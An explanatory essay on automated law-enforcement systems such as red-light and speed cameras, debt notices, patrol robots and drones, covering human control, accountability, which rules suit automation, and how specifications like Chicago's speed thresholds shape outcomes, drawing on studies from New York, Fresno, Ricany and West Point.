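# Controlling autonomous law-enforcement systems that act under narrow rules, and answering for what they do

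## What autonomous enforcement systems are and what it means to control them

An autonomous enforcement system is a machine or computer program that detects a breach of a rule, works out who committed it and responds, with little or no help from a person. Red-light and speed cameras are the most familiar kind. Governments also use robots that watch street corners, drones that fly to emergency calls, and software that sends debt and fraud notices. Most of these systems apply narrow rules, meaning rules with few conditions, all of which a machine can measure or look up, such as whether the light was red or the rider wore a helmet. The systems are far less versatile than a police officer, but they work faster and reach many more people, so a single fault can produce thousands of wrong accusations before anyone notices.

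The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and three academics at the US Military Academy proposed a definition that fits nearly all of these systems. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) counts as automated law enforcement any computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that someone has committed a crime or is about to, and then responds. The response may be only a message to the police or a warning to the subject, the person against whom the system acts. "Crime" is a strong word for most of what these systems detect; New York, for example, treats a camera violation much as it treats a parking ticket. Including such minor responses in the definition is useful because a machine that only issues warnings can still issue them to the wrong people.

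Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into three stages. Surveillance continues until a person or device has flagged a possible offence. Analysis establishes who did it and whether it was a breach; in a criminal case, it includes the trial. Action imposes the consequence, from a mailed ticket to a prison term. An agency can automate any one of these stages and leave the others to people, though automating one tends to strain the next. Cameras that run all day flag more cars than a small office can check, which gives the agency a reason to automate the checking too.

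### A red-light camera, stage by stage

New York City has used red-light cameras for three decades. The city Department of Transportation's *New York City Red Light Camera Program Review* (2024) describes how they work. Sensors in the roadway register a vehicle crossing on red and trigger a digital camera 50 to 100 feet behind the stop line. The camera takes a series of photographs, each showing the vehicle, the intersection and the red signal. This completes the surveillance without any human involvement. The photographs may not show an ambulance coming up behind the car, which an officer on the corner might have seen.

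An official decides in advance how strictly a red-light camera enforces the rule. Many programs allow a grace period of up to half a second after the light turns red, according to *Red light running*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. This grace period is a tolerance, the margin by which a driver must exceed a limit before the system acts. The official sets it once for all drivers, whereas a traffic officer sets it car by car.

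People re-enter the process at the analysis stage, when technicians employed by the city look at every photograph and decide whether the evidence supports a notice. They issue none if any part of the vehicle had entered the intersection before the light turned red. They do not try to identify the driver, because state law makes the registered owner liable whoever was at the wheel. In effect, the legislature wrote the rule to fit what a camera can establish, so the technicians only have to read the license plate and look up an address.

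California treats a camera ticket like one from a traffic officer, and the reviewer there has more to do. Hartzog and colleagues cite a journalist's account of Steve Silva, a Modesto police officer with 34 years' service who personally approved every ticket. Redflex, the company behind the cameras, usually had about 40 cases waiting for him each morning. He spent a few hours checking the light and the line and comparing the driver's face with motor-vehicle records. He rejected about 20 percent of the cases, some for poor pictures and others because a large vehicle hid the line. He was one officer in one city, more than a decade ago, but without his review about eight more people a day would have received tickets on evidence he found inadequate.

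Taking action requires almost no people, because a program can print and mail the notice. In New York, the notice includes three photographs and a $50 fine, and it adds no points to anyone's license. An owner with an excuse must wait for the appeal to reach a person with discretion, the power not to enforce, or to enforce less severely, in a particular case. The owner can explain only on appeal that a thief had the car, or that the driver pulled forward to let an emergency vehicle through, both of which IIHS lists as possible grounds for appeal.

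### Autonomy comes in degrees

New York's cameras run alone at one stage and under close review at the next, so the label "automated" describes them poorly. Hartzog and colleagues suggest grading each stage separately, much as engineers grade self-driving cars from level 0 to level 5. The grade would depend on whether people do the watching or review the decisions, whether the step runs at human or machine speed, and whether anyone is physically at the scene. At one extreme, an Iowa City ordinance barred automatic traffic devices unless an officer was present, witnessed the violation and personally handed over the ticket. At the other, the same article sketches a camera system that reads the plate, retrieves the driving record, decides the case by algorithm and mails the citation after a cursory human glance.

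*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a similar spectrum for mobile robots. Bomb-disposal robots mostly work by remote control. Under supervisory control, an officer sends the robot somewhere, follows its progress and overrides it when necessary. Under executive control, the officer sets only a general goal, such as a patrol, and the robot carries it out, sometimes with nobody watching. The same robot can operate at different points on the spectrum, depending on the task.

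The table places five kinds of system on the three stages, in the form that each usually takes or, for language-model agents, could take.

| Kind of system | Surveillance | Analysis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic camera | Machine | Machine proposes, a reviewer decides | Machine mails the notice |
| Debt or fraud notice | Machine compares records | Machine, unless the agency adds a reviewer | Machine sends the demand |
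| Patrol robot | Machine | Machine for warnings, police for penalties | Machine warns, police penalise |
| Drone sent to an emergency call | A caller raises the alarm, the drone films | People | People |
| Language-model agent | Machine searches records and footage | Machine could do it | Machine could do it |

Traffic cameras are the established example. IIHS counted 351 US communities with red-light cameras during 2025, and its *U.S. speed camera communities* (2026) lists 342 with speed cameras in January 2026. Since 2012, more towns have ended red-light camera programs than have started them, but some of the remaining programs are growing quickly. In January 2026, New York City began expanding its program from 150 intersections to 600, which it planned to finish by the end of the year (NYC DOT, 2026).

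Debt and fraud notices rely on records rather than cameras. A program compares two sets of records, such as the wages an employer reported and the benefits an agency paid, infers that someone received too much in benefits, and sends a demand. This fits the definition only if a feed of records counts as an unattended sensor. It should count, because the program draws a conclusion about a person from data that nobody is watching. Such systems can easily become the most autonomous of the five, because every step already happens inside a computer and an agency that wants a human check has to add one.

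The best-documented patrol robots are in China. In May 2026, Hangzhou put 15 of them on traffic duty, each 1.88 metres tall, on wheels and dressed as a police officer. According to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the robot speaks a reminder when it detects a rider over the stop line or without a helmet. If three reminders fail, it files the evidence and sends it to a police warning centre. Human officers handle any further enforcement (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). By August, the manufacturer, SUPCON, had nearly 50 robots in about eight cities and expected close to 200 by the end of the year, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

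SUPCON says the Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and recognise violations with over 95 percent accuracy. Reuters could not verify the company's figures on warnings and their effects, and "accuracy" can mean several things. If it means that up to one warning in twenty is mistaken, as many as 8,500 of the warnings were false positives, issued when there was no violation. That error rate would be a scandal if the robots issued fines, but a mistaken spoken reminder is only a nuisance.

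Robots have been used less in the United States. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reports that the news site Proof News found at least 21 security robot systems deployed across the country in the past decade.

Drones are spreading much faster. In a "drone as first responder" program, a drone leaves a rooftop box when an emergency call comes in, flies a pre-programmed route and streams video to a pilot at a desk and to officers on their way. A department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, and in April 2025 the agency simplified the application. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* reports that this led to more than 950 waivers in eight months. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier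 Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies held a waiver by February 2026. The FAA had granted only 976 between 2018, when the first program began, and April 2025.

Not every waiver holder has launched a program, so fewer drones are on call than these figures suggest. New programs keep appearing, though. Sterling Heights, Michigan, now has three docking stations from which a drone can take off in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). In Pearland, Texas, the former officer who started the program told the FAA that drones arrive three to six minutes before officers and that drones alone resolve about a quarter of emergency calls.

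Strictly speaking, a drone that only films is not an enforcement system, because it determines nothing about anybody. People watch the video and decide what to do. But the gap is small. One pilot can already supervise several aircraft, and EFF point out that very little extra software turns drone footage into input for a license-plate reader, a change that the police-technology company Flock Safety made to its own drones in 2025. (Robots and drones that can use force are a rarer matter, with rules of their own.)

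Software agents built on language models, programs that pursue a goal by reading text and operating other software, are the newest kind of autonomous enforcement system and so far the least used. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes American police using AI to search and sort digital evidence and to draft reports from body-camera footage. The experts in the article describe a more active role for AI in investigations as still to come. What these agents mainly lack is permission. An agent that can already search the records and draft the report could also send a penalty notice if an agency gave it access to the mailing system.

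### Less able than an officer, and much faster

Deployed systems can't do most of a police officer's work, but each does more of its one task than any police force could. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of Knightscope's K5, a 300-pound patrol robot whose maker claimed that it could scan 1,500 license plates a minute at an estimated cost of $6.25 an hour, a dollar under the federal minimum wage.

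One of their experiments shows the effect of persistence. They calculated that a system sampling a car's speed continuously could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets on an hour's commute, though nobody would run a system that way. Police had at most two cars on that route on any given day, and often none, so the same driver had ordinarily driven it without a ticket. The speed limit was the same law in both cases, but the legislators who passed it could assume that officers would catch few people and let some of those go.

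Narrow rules can leave out context that matters. If one driver speeds to get a patient to hospital and another speeds to show off to friends, a fixed procedure based only on speed sends both the same ticket. An officer at the roadside can see the patient and take the emergency into account, but the designers of an automated system have to decide on every exception in advance.

An enforcement system that makes no allowances reflects a choice by the people who specified it, not a limit on what AI can do in late 2026. When Hartzog and colleagues argued in 2015 that machines read human situations poorly, one of their examples was the trouble that IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, had with slang. Current language models handle slang easily, and one could read a driver's letter about the trip to the hospital and ask for the admission record. The Hangzhou robot has a language model on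 board, but it gives directions to tourists, while image-recognition software picks out the violations. Designers understandably keep the enforcement part simple, because a fixed procedure is cheap and gives the same output for the same input, so an agency can test it.

### Being able to stop a system, and having to answer for it

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, interrupt and change what a system does, in time for it to matter. Accountability means that identified people must explain the system's acts and bear consequences for them. A system can have one without the other, as two invented cases made of ordinary parts show.

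An agency may be able to stop an automated system at any time even though nobody has to explain its errors or pay for them. Suppose a benefits agency's software mails repayment demands, and the head of the agency can halt the mailings with a phone call. A woman receives a demand for money she never owed. The agency tells her the software did the calculation, the software company says it used the agency's formula, and the office that supplied the wage records says it never accused anyone.

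Suppose that a police sergeant's name appears on every camera ticket in a town. She defends the tickets in court, and her chief disciplines her if they turn out to be wrong. A software update shifts the cameras' timing, and careful drivers start to receive fines. The sergeant spots the problem by noon, but the cameras run on the supplier's servers, her contact there does not answer the phone, and the notices go out at five o'clock. She is clearly answerable for the mistake but can do nothing to stop it. She lacks meaningful human control, which requires information, time, competence and the authority to change the outcome. Disciplining her would not fix the cameras, just as an off switch did not help the woman with the false debt.

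Both stories depend on the roles of four parties. The operator is the public body that deploys the system and in whose name it acts. The vendor builds, supplies or runs it. The subject receives the notice. The legislature writes the rule and decides how far its enforcement may be automated. In New York the operator is the Department of Transportation and the vendor is Verra Mobility, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, DOT Commissioner Rodriguez Prepare for Expansion of Red-Light Cameras* (2025).

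These parties often want different things. A vendor that earned a share of each fine would gain from every extra violation, so NYC DOT gives its vendors no part of the money. Cities also have a financial stake. Philadelphia took in $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013, and IIHS lists a drop in citations among the common reasons for shutting a program down, even though fewer citations should be the goal of a safety program. The subjects of enforcement also vote, and in Arlington, Texas, 59 percent of voters supported banning the cameras.

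Anyone who calls a system "under control" therefore needs to say whose control they mean. A system can do exactly what its operator asks and still exceed what the legislature allowed or what its subjects will accept. New York's department had wanted cameras at 1,325 intersections, about a tenth of those with signals, but state law allowed only 150 until the legislature raised the cap to 600. Under the old limit, the city had equipment at 168 intersections and switched it on in rotation so that no more than 150 were active at once.

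## Deciding which rules and which steps to hand to a machine

New York's cap limited how many intersections the city could watch, but somebody first had to decide that cameras were a suitable way to enforce the rule against running red lights. An operator can approach that decision by asking four questions about the rule. Can a machine measure every condition the rule sets? Does guilt depend on intent or on an excuse? How severe is the consequence, and can anyone undo it? Did the legislators who wrote the rule expect most breaches to go unpunished?

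Two rules show how the questions work. One is an ordinary speed limit. The other is an invented but typical public-disorder rule, which forbids disorderly behavior likely to alarm others unless the person has a reasonable excuse.

### Four questions about a rule

Speeding is easy to measure, since a camera can record a car's speed and look up the limit, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one offence. The essay *Ideal enforcement* gives the example of a motorist who speeds for two separate 20-minute periods within an hour. Depending on how one counts, the motorist has broken the limit once, twice or forty times. This is one reason why 52 programmers who each coded the same speed limits produced very different numbers of tickets.

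The disorder rule fails because no sensor measures "disorderly" or "alarm". A microphone can measure loudness, but a street party can be as loud as a brawl. A current language model could classify a described scene as "disorderly", but its answer would be a judgment that the agency could not check against any measurement. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail for a related reason: programmers try to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility that lawyers use.

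Speeding is usually an offence whatever the driver intended, but a driver may still have an excuse. Many crimes allow a defence of necessity for someone who broke the law to prevent a worse harm. Hartzog and colleagues mention a person under a restraining order whose only way home is a bridge inside the forbidden area, so a location tracker would report a breach every time they went home. Good excuses for speeding are rare enough that an operator can leave them for a person to consider on appeal. In disorder cases, the dispute is often entirely about the excuse, so a person has to consider it before any action against the subject.

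On severity, Pasquale is happy for a chatbot to issue fishing licences, but he notes that even enthusiasts for legal automation do not want robot judges handing out prison sentences. A city can refund a fine, unlike a night in a cell. Even so, *Speed Trap or Poverty Trap?*, by Mello, found that a $175 ticket pushed poor drivers into financial distress resembling that of a $950 loss of income. A refund three months later may come too late to pay the rent. Errors therefore do less damage when an operator mails a notice and waits for payment than when it takes the money straight from a bank account.

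The question about legislators' expectations is the easiest to forget. Officials set many speed limits so that about 15 percent of drivers will break them, according to *Ideal enforcement*. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a Maryland highway where anyone who obeyed the limit of 55 miles per hour would risk being hit from behind. He calls strict laws with weak enforcement "optimal hypocrisy" because the law satisfies the activists who wanted it, while the weak enforcement spares the more numerous moderate voters. A machine that enforced such a limit exactly would impose a rule that few people had agreed to.

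| Question | Speed limit | Public-disorder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine measure every condition? | Yes, once someone defines a single offence | No |
| Does guilt depend on intent or excuse? | Seldom, and a person can hear excuses on appeal | Often |
| How severe and reversible is the consequence? | Usually a modest, refundable fine | Possibly removal or arrest |
| Did legislators expect most breaches to go unpunished? | Yes, so the operator needs a tolerance | Probably, and no number can express the tolerance |

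For the speed limit, a machine can do the surveillance, most of the analysis and the mailing, while an officer checks the evidence and a person hears appeals. For the disorder rule, a machine should at most draw an officer's attention to a noise, and the officer then has to go and look.

### What automation buys

Unlike police officers, a speed camera treats all cars travelling at the same speed alike. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, a 2025 analysis of 19 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, found that minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. In its summary of the paper, the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, suggests that speed cameras could reduce such selective enforcement, but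 cautions that the result may not hold outside Florida or among other drivers.

Officers' leniency is uneven too. Goncalves and Mello (2021) found in *A Few Bad Apples?* that Florida Highway Patrol officers gave fewer discounts on speeding tickets to minority drivers than to white drivers. They estimated that 42 percent of the officers discriminated.

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with estimates of who was driving on each road. Camera tickets matched the racial mix of drivers more closely than police stops did. Black drivers still received slightly more camera tickets than their share of the traffic would predict, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. The researchers could not say why, and they had to infer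 the race of drivers ticketed by camera from the neighbourhood where the ticket was sent.

Enforcing traffic rules by camera also doesn't require pulling anyone over. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, points out that officers often use a traffic stop as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. If police made fewer stops once the cameras were up, there would be fewer of these searches and fewer chances for a roadside encounter to turn violent.

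Automated tickets also change how people drive. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, analysed 26 million rides past speed cameras in Ricany, a commuter town of 16,000 people outside Prague. Cameras at both ends of a measured stretch time every car, so the data include rides within the speed limit. The police chose to ticket only cars going at least 14 km/h over the limit and never published that threshold. An officer verifies each case before the town sends the owner a fine of about $39, or about $82 if the measured speed was at least 23 km/h over the limit.

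The secret threshold allowed a regression-discontinuity design, a comparison of cases just on either side of a cutoff. A driver recorded at 13.9 km/h over the limit is much like one recorded at 14.1, and neither knew where the line was, but only one qualified for a ticket. Dušek and Traxler took each car's highest speed over four months. They then compared how cars just above and just below the line behaved during another four months, starting when the first tickets could have gone out. Some cars above the line received their tickets late or never, so the share of rides that followed a ticket jumped by about 79 percentage points at the line, not by 100. They corrected for this with a ratio:

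effect of a ticket = (jump in the outcome at the threshold) ÷ (jump in the share of ticketed rides at the threshold)

A ticket reduced the share of rides above the speed limit by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third. The share of rides fast enough for another ticket fell by 70 percent, from 0.7 to 0.2 percent, and average speed fell by 3 percent. A separate analysis of the same cars before and after their tickets gave almost identical results and showed no return to speeding two years later. The higher fine made no statistically significant difference for the average car, but that comparison included only about 16,000 cars, so it could have missed a modest effect.

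A mild, refundable penalty worked here, even with the officer's check. In another study, Dušek and Traxler compared swift and delayed tickets and found no robust difference in later speeding. An operator therefore has little reason to skip human review just to save a few days.

The Ricany study measures the effect of a ticket, not of replacing officers with cameras, because the cameras recorded ticketed and unticketed drivers alike. Enforcement in Ricany was also far from complete. Cars that never received a ticket broke the limit on about one ride in eight, yet only 0.3 percent of all rides were fast enough for a ticket. Most of the change in ticketed drivers' speeds was a shift to below the legal limit, and they did not learn to drive just under the hidden ticketing threshold. Dušek and Traxler conclude that keeping the threshold secret can make tickets more effective.

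### The case for keeping some inefficiency

*Ideal enforcement* distinguishes perfect enforcement, which is complete, from ideal enforcement, which is best for society. The essay mentions a suggestion that perfect compliance with existing traffic rules could cut road deaths by just over half. But perfect enforcement of every law would also catch people who drive unregistered cars from illegal apartments to unlawful jobs, and who get by because nobody checks.

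Hartzog and colleagues want operators to preserve some slack on purpose. Their theory of inefficiently automated law enforcement has roughly these steps:

1. Legislators wrote most existing laws when enforcement was expensive, and expected many breaches to go unpunished.
2. Automation brings the cost of each case close to zero, and cheap enforcement encourages more enforcement.
3. Designers cannot foresee every case in which enforcing the rule would be wrong.
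4. Society needs some room for lawbreaking, because disobedience is one way in which bad laws change.
5. Whoever automates one stage of enforcement should therefore keep or add a proportionate amount of inefficiency and human judgment at another.

In practice, if machines do the watching, people review what they flag. If machines make the decisions, people review those, and if machines impose the penalties, people hear the appeals. The law can also restrain enforcement, for example by requiring police to obtain authorisation before attaching a GPS tracker to a car. Hartzog and colleagues would even protect some countermeasures by the public, including masks that defeat facial recognition.

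The claim about legislators is strong for speeding and weak for murder, which nobody wants to see go unpunished. Where it holds, it matters because certain detection can greatly increase the expected penalty. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, a would-be offender weighs this penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A $100 fine with a 0.4 percent chance of punishment has an expected cost of 40 cents. With certain detection the cost is $100, or 250 times as much, although no legislator voted for an increase. However, the operator or the legislature could correct this by lowering the fine, without keeping enforcement inefficient.

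The claim about foresight still holds with better AI, because the sensor often can't detect the facts that excuse someone. A human reviewer who sees only the same photographs will miss those facts too, so human judgment helps most at a stage where the person can supply them. Pasquale also wants a human there because due process requires a responsible human being to state the reasons for a decision.

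Hartzog and colleagues cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King on disobedience. These examples are a good reason to keep machines from enforcing rules about protest, but they give little reason to keep them from enforcing the speed limit against someone driving 70 past a school.

The conclusion is the weakest part. Inefficiency has no unit, so an operator cannot tell whether it has preserved a proportionate amount. It also matters who bears the inefficiency. An appeals line that keeps callers on hold for an hour is inefficient, but the burden falls on the person who was wrongly ticketed, an asymmetry that Hartzog and colleagues criticise. Their theory is more useful as advice about where to put human judgment than as a rule about how much inefficiency to preserve.

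Critics of official leniency reply that mercy is unfair when it depends on which officer stops you, and that it gets people killed. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Goncalves and Mello, 2025) provides evidence for this from 1.7 million Florida speeding tickets. Officers there often write down a lower speed than they observed. Nearly a third of tickets are for exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75. Some officers often reduce the speed and others never do, so Goncalves and Mello could compare similar drivers who happened to meet a strict or a lenient officer.

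They found that raising a fine by $125 reduced a driver's chance of a new traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points, and slightly reduced crashes. If every driver had paid the full fine, the reoffending rate would have been 2.2 percent lower. Officers appeared to save harsh fines for the drivers most likely to reoffend, which many people would call fair. But those drivers responded less to a harsh fine than the drivers who were fined less would have.

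A fall of 2.2 percent is small, and the study measured crashes, not deaths. But about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2020, and by standard estimates speeding causes at least a third of fatal crashes, so even a small change could save lives. That and the racial pattern in discounts make a good argument against leaving leniency to individual officers. Hartzog and colleagues concede that removing discretion has advantages in some areas.

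An operator can be lenient to everyone equally, so this is not an argument for full enforcement. California's speed-camera law starts its fines at 11 miles per hour over the limit. A published tolerance combined with a human appeal keeps some of the leniency that legislators expected, without letting an officer choose who benefits. Judging by Ricany, publishing the tolerance may weaken the deterrent, since drivers who know the threshold can drive right up to it.

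### Fresno tries full detection

Fresno, California, has restricted summer lawn watering to three nights a week since the mid-1990s. Five part-time inspectors looked for offenders. In the summer of 2016, 68 percent of households broke the rule at least once, and the city penalised 0.4 percent of violations. Yet every single-family house had a smart meter that reported its water use every fifteen minutes.

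In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) worked with the city to test enforcement by meter from July to September 2018. They randomly assigned nearly 100,000 households to twelve groups, three under the inspectors and nine under the meters. The groups faced either the usual penalties (a warning for the first month with a violation, $50 for the second, $100 for the third) or fines at half or a quarter of that level. Because a meter cannot distinguish outdoor from indoor use, the city presumed that a household in the metered groups was watering outdoors if it used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons in an hour, depending on the group. Every household received a letter explaining its treatment.

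The share of households fined rose from 0.1 percent under the inspectors to 14 percent under the meters. Violations fell by 17 percent and water use by about 3 percent, and some of the saving lasted into the autumn, after the restrictions had ended. Lower fines worked about as well as higher ones. Even with perfect detection, 47 percent of metered households still exceeded 300 gallons during banned hours in a typical month, compared with 51 percent of the others.

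Browne and colleagues report that complaints and disputes rose by 1,102 percent, although the monthly averages in their results imply an increase nearer 640 percent. Fewer than one in a hundred metered households complained in a given month, but the city still had to suspend penalties for twelve days in August while staff worked through the backlog of calls. Some callers alleged faulty meters. Another 176 calls came from people who said they had been filling, draining or using a pool, pond or spa, which the threshold did not distinguish from watering a lawn. Heavy users and households in wealthier areas called most, although households saved a similar percentage of water across income levels.

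Customers also complained to council members, some of whom spoke of "Big Brother". The city imposed a moratorium on fines the day after the trial ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine to $100, allow more watering hours and raise the threshold to 400 gallons. The same vote banned fines based on meter readings, and inspectors resumed enforcement.

Browne and colleagues treat this as politics limiting a technology that worked, but it also looks like voters discovering what their law required. For two decades Fresno had a strict rule that cost almost nobody anything, and within months of starting to enforce it seriously, the council decided the rule was too strict. A higher threshold at the start might have saved the program, since households with higher thresholds made fewer calls, though they also saved less water. The experiment also caused some of the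 trouble, because some callers objected to the lottery that had given households different thresholds and fines.

### Rules written for one person at a time

So far the machine has applied a rule that people wrote. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett foresee machines that would also issue "microdirectives", instructions telling one person how to comply with the law in a specific situation. In *AI and Microdirectives*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney warn that such instructions could greatly widen the range of laws that machines enforce.

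A duty to drive at a reasonably safe speed is too vague for a camera to enforce. But a system with weather and traffic data could order a particular driver to stay below 43 km/h for the next two kilometres, and a camera could easily check whether she did. The disorder rule could be enforced the same way. A patrol robot would not have to prove that a group on a corner was disorderly if it could order them to leave by nine o'clock and record who stayed. The judgment about disorder would still be made, but inside the software that issued the order, where the people on the corner could not dispute it.

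Schneier and Penney fear that such orders would become too numerous and opaque for anyone to challenge in court. They also cite Penney's finding that personalised legal threats from an authority can make people less willing to speak or act freely. They would require systems that people can understand, and would extend proposed bans on facial recognition to other surveillance that enables automated enforcement. They would allow personalised enforcement only where it is unlikely to intimidate people, as in routine administration.

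The closest existing example they offer is the automated copyright notice, which tells a website to remove a particular item or show that it is lawful. The Hangzhou robots' reminders are a milder case, because the rider can look up the helmet rule and find that it applies to everyone, while a microdirective may exist only for the person who receives it. An operator considering such a system should therefore ask whether a machine can measure the conditions of the law that the legislature passed, and not only whether someone obeyed the machine's own order, which almost any machine can measure.

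## Writing a legal rule as instructions and testing the result

Turning even a speed limit, one of the most measurable laws, into instructions for a computer requires decisions the legislature never made. Before a system acts on anyone, the operator needs to write those decisions down and check on real cases that the program follows them.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to automate the enforcement of the same speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US Military Academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked separately for two weeks and wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

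The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute. The researchers put together a second file by hand, with realistic speed limits for the route. Every programmer therefore had exact figures for both speed and limit.

The researchers gave three groups different instructions. One had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains the first as punishing every violation and the second as tolerating minor ones. The third group received a written specification of what the program should do. A computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed it, and the researchers also talked the group through it.

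The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students who had coded the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and the exception wanted a back door for herself.

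Shay and colleagues concluded that results can vary widely unless the responsible legislature or agency takes precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. They also cautioned against leaving the coding to outside companies, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even the details that look minor. A specification lets that person make the decisions it covers, but each programmer still has to guess at anything it leaves out.

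The students had no legal training, but Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites a study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people also diverged when coding the Australian Copyright Act, unless they had first agreed on key terms. An agency today might well ask a language model to write the program. Writing it would involve the same choices, and the model could make them without anyone at the agency noticing them.

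### The choices a specification has to settle

Suppose a car reports its speed once a second. On one trip it exceeds the limit three times, for 40, 5 and 2 seconds, with peaks of 9, 4 and 1 km/h over. How many tickets the driver gets depends on the rule in the specification.

| Rule | Tickets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading above the limit | 47 | 40 + 5 + 2 readings |
| One ticket per episode above the limit | 3 | Three separate episodes |
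| One ticket per episode, with a tolerance of 5 km/h | 1 | Only the longest episode exceeds the tolerance |
| One ticket per episode, with a tolerance of 10 km/h | 0 | No episode exceeds the tolerance |

If the program issues one ticket for each reading, the penalty also depends on how often the sensor takes one. Two readings a second would give 94 tickets for the same driving, while one every ten seconds would give between four and six.

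Counting episodes avoids this problem, but the specification must then define when an episode ends. If the driver dropped below the limit for three seconds between the two longer episodes, a rule that merges episodes less than ten seconds apart would produce two tickets instead of three.

Missing data cause similar problems. If the sensor fails for two seconds in the middle of the 40-second episode, a program that treats the gap as the end of an offence will issue an extra ticket. A cautious specification would count the two parts as one offence but never treat a missing reading as evidence of speeding. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual pay and used the estimates as evidence.

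A tolerance protects drivers who are trying to comply. In the West Point data, the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit. No driver can hold a speed exactly, so a program without a tolerance would penalize people for speeding caused by the terrain.

The City of Chicago's *Automated Speed Enforcement Frequently Asked Questions* outlines a real specification. The table lists the main choices alongside the city's answers.

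| Choice | Chicago's published answer |
|---|---|
| Sampling: how does the system measure and confirm a speed? | Radar triggers two consecutive photographs, and the second validates the recorded speed |
| Tolerance: how far over the limit must a driver go? | 6 mph for a $35 fine, 11 mph for a $100 fine |
| Unit of offence: when do two detections count as one? | A driver has a defence if an officer issued a speeding citation within 15 minutes and an eighth of a mile |
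| Exemptions: whom does the system spare? | Authorised emergency vehicles, and owners whose car or plates were stolen |
| Data sources: which limit applies, and who is liable? | The posted limit, or 20 mph near schools at certain times; the registered owner, or the lessee of a leased car |
| Missing data: what happens when a record is incomplete? | The FAQ gives no rule |

These answers still leave a programmer with questions. Near a school, the limit is 20 mph between 7 am and 4 pm on school days "when children are present", and otherwise it is normally 30. A car doing 27 during those hours is therefore speeding only if a child is present. The full specification has to set out who or what establishes that a child was present, and whether a sixteen-year-old counts. Similarly, the defence against double ticketing covers a citation from an officer but not citations from two cameras on the same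 street.

A written specification can also be wrong. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguity in Italian electoral law, describes a failure in New South Wales's electronic vote count. The legislation was ambiguous about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" one. The official specification gave one rule in prose and a conflicting rule in pseudocode, a sketch of the program in near-English. The certified software followed the defective reading and changed the outcome of a council election.

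To make such errors easier to find, the specification should record why someone chose each rule. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that explaining how a program works does not explain why the coder read the law that way. A judge who sees "merge episodes less than ten seconds apart" can tell what the program does, but needs to know who chose ten seconds and why to decide whether the choice was lawful.

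### How one number changed Chicago's policy

On 1 March 2021, Chicago began fining drivers at 6 mph over the limit, without changing the posted speed limits. The previous threshold was 10 mph over according to ProPublica, but 11 according to WBEZ's *Would lowering the citywide speed limit actually slow down Chicago drivers?* (2024).

WBEZ found that the cameras recorded just over 27,000 violations in February 2021 and more than 326,000 in March, a twelvefold rise. The number of cameras grew from nearly 125 to 138 over the same period, which could explain only a small part of the increase. In all of 2021 the city issued 2,667,788 speed-camera tickets, up 273 percent from the year before, Tucker reported for CBS.

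Drivers adjusted slowly. In the year to February 2024 there were still about 2.3 million violations, 210 percent more than in the last full year under the old threshold. The Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group critical of the cameras, published *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds* (Rossi, 2026). The report counts far fewer tickets than other reports do, but its figures show the same pattern. In 2025, 529,529 of the 653,315 tickets, or 81 percent, were for driving 6 to 10 mph over the limit, which would not have led to a ticket under the old threshold.

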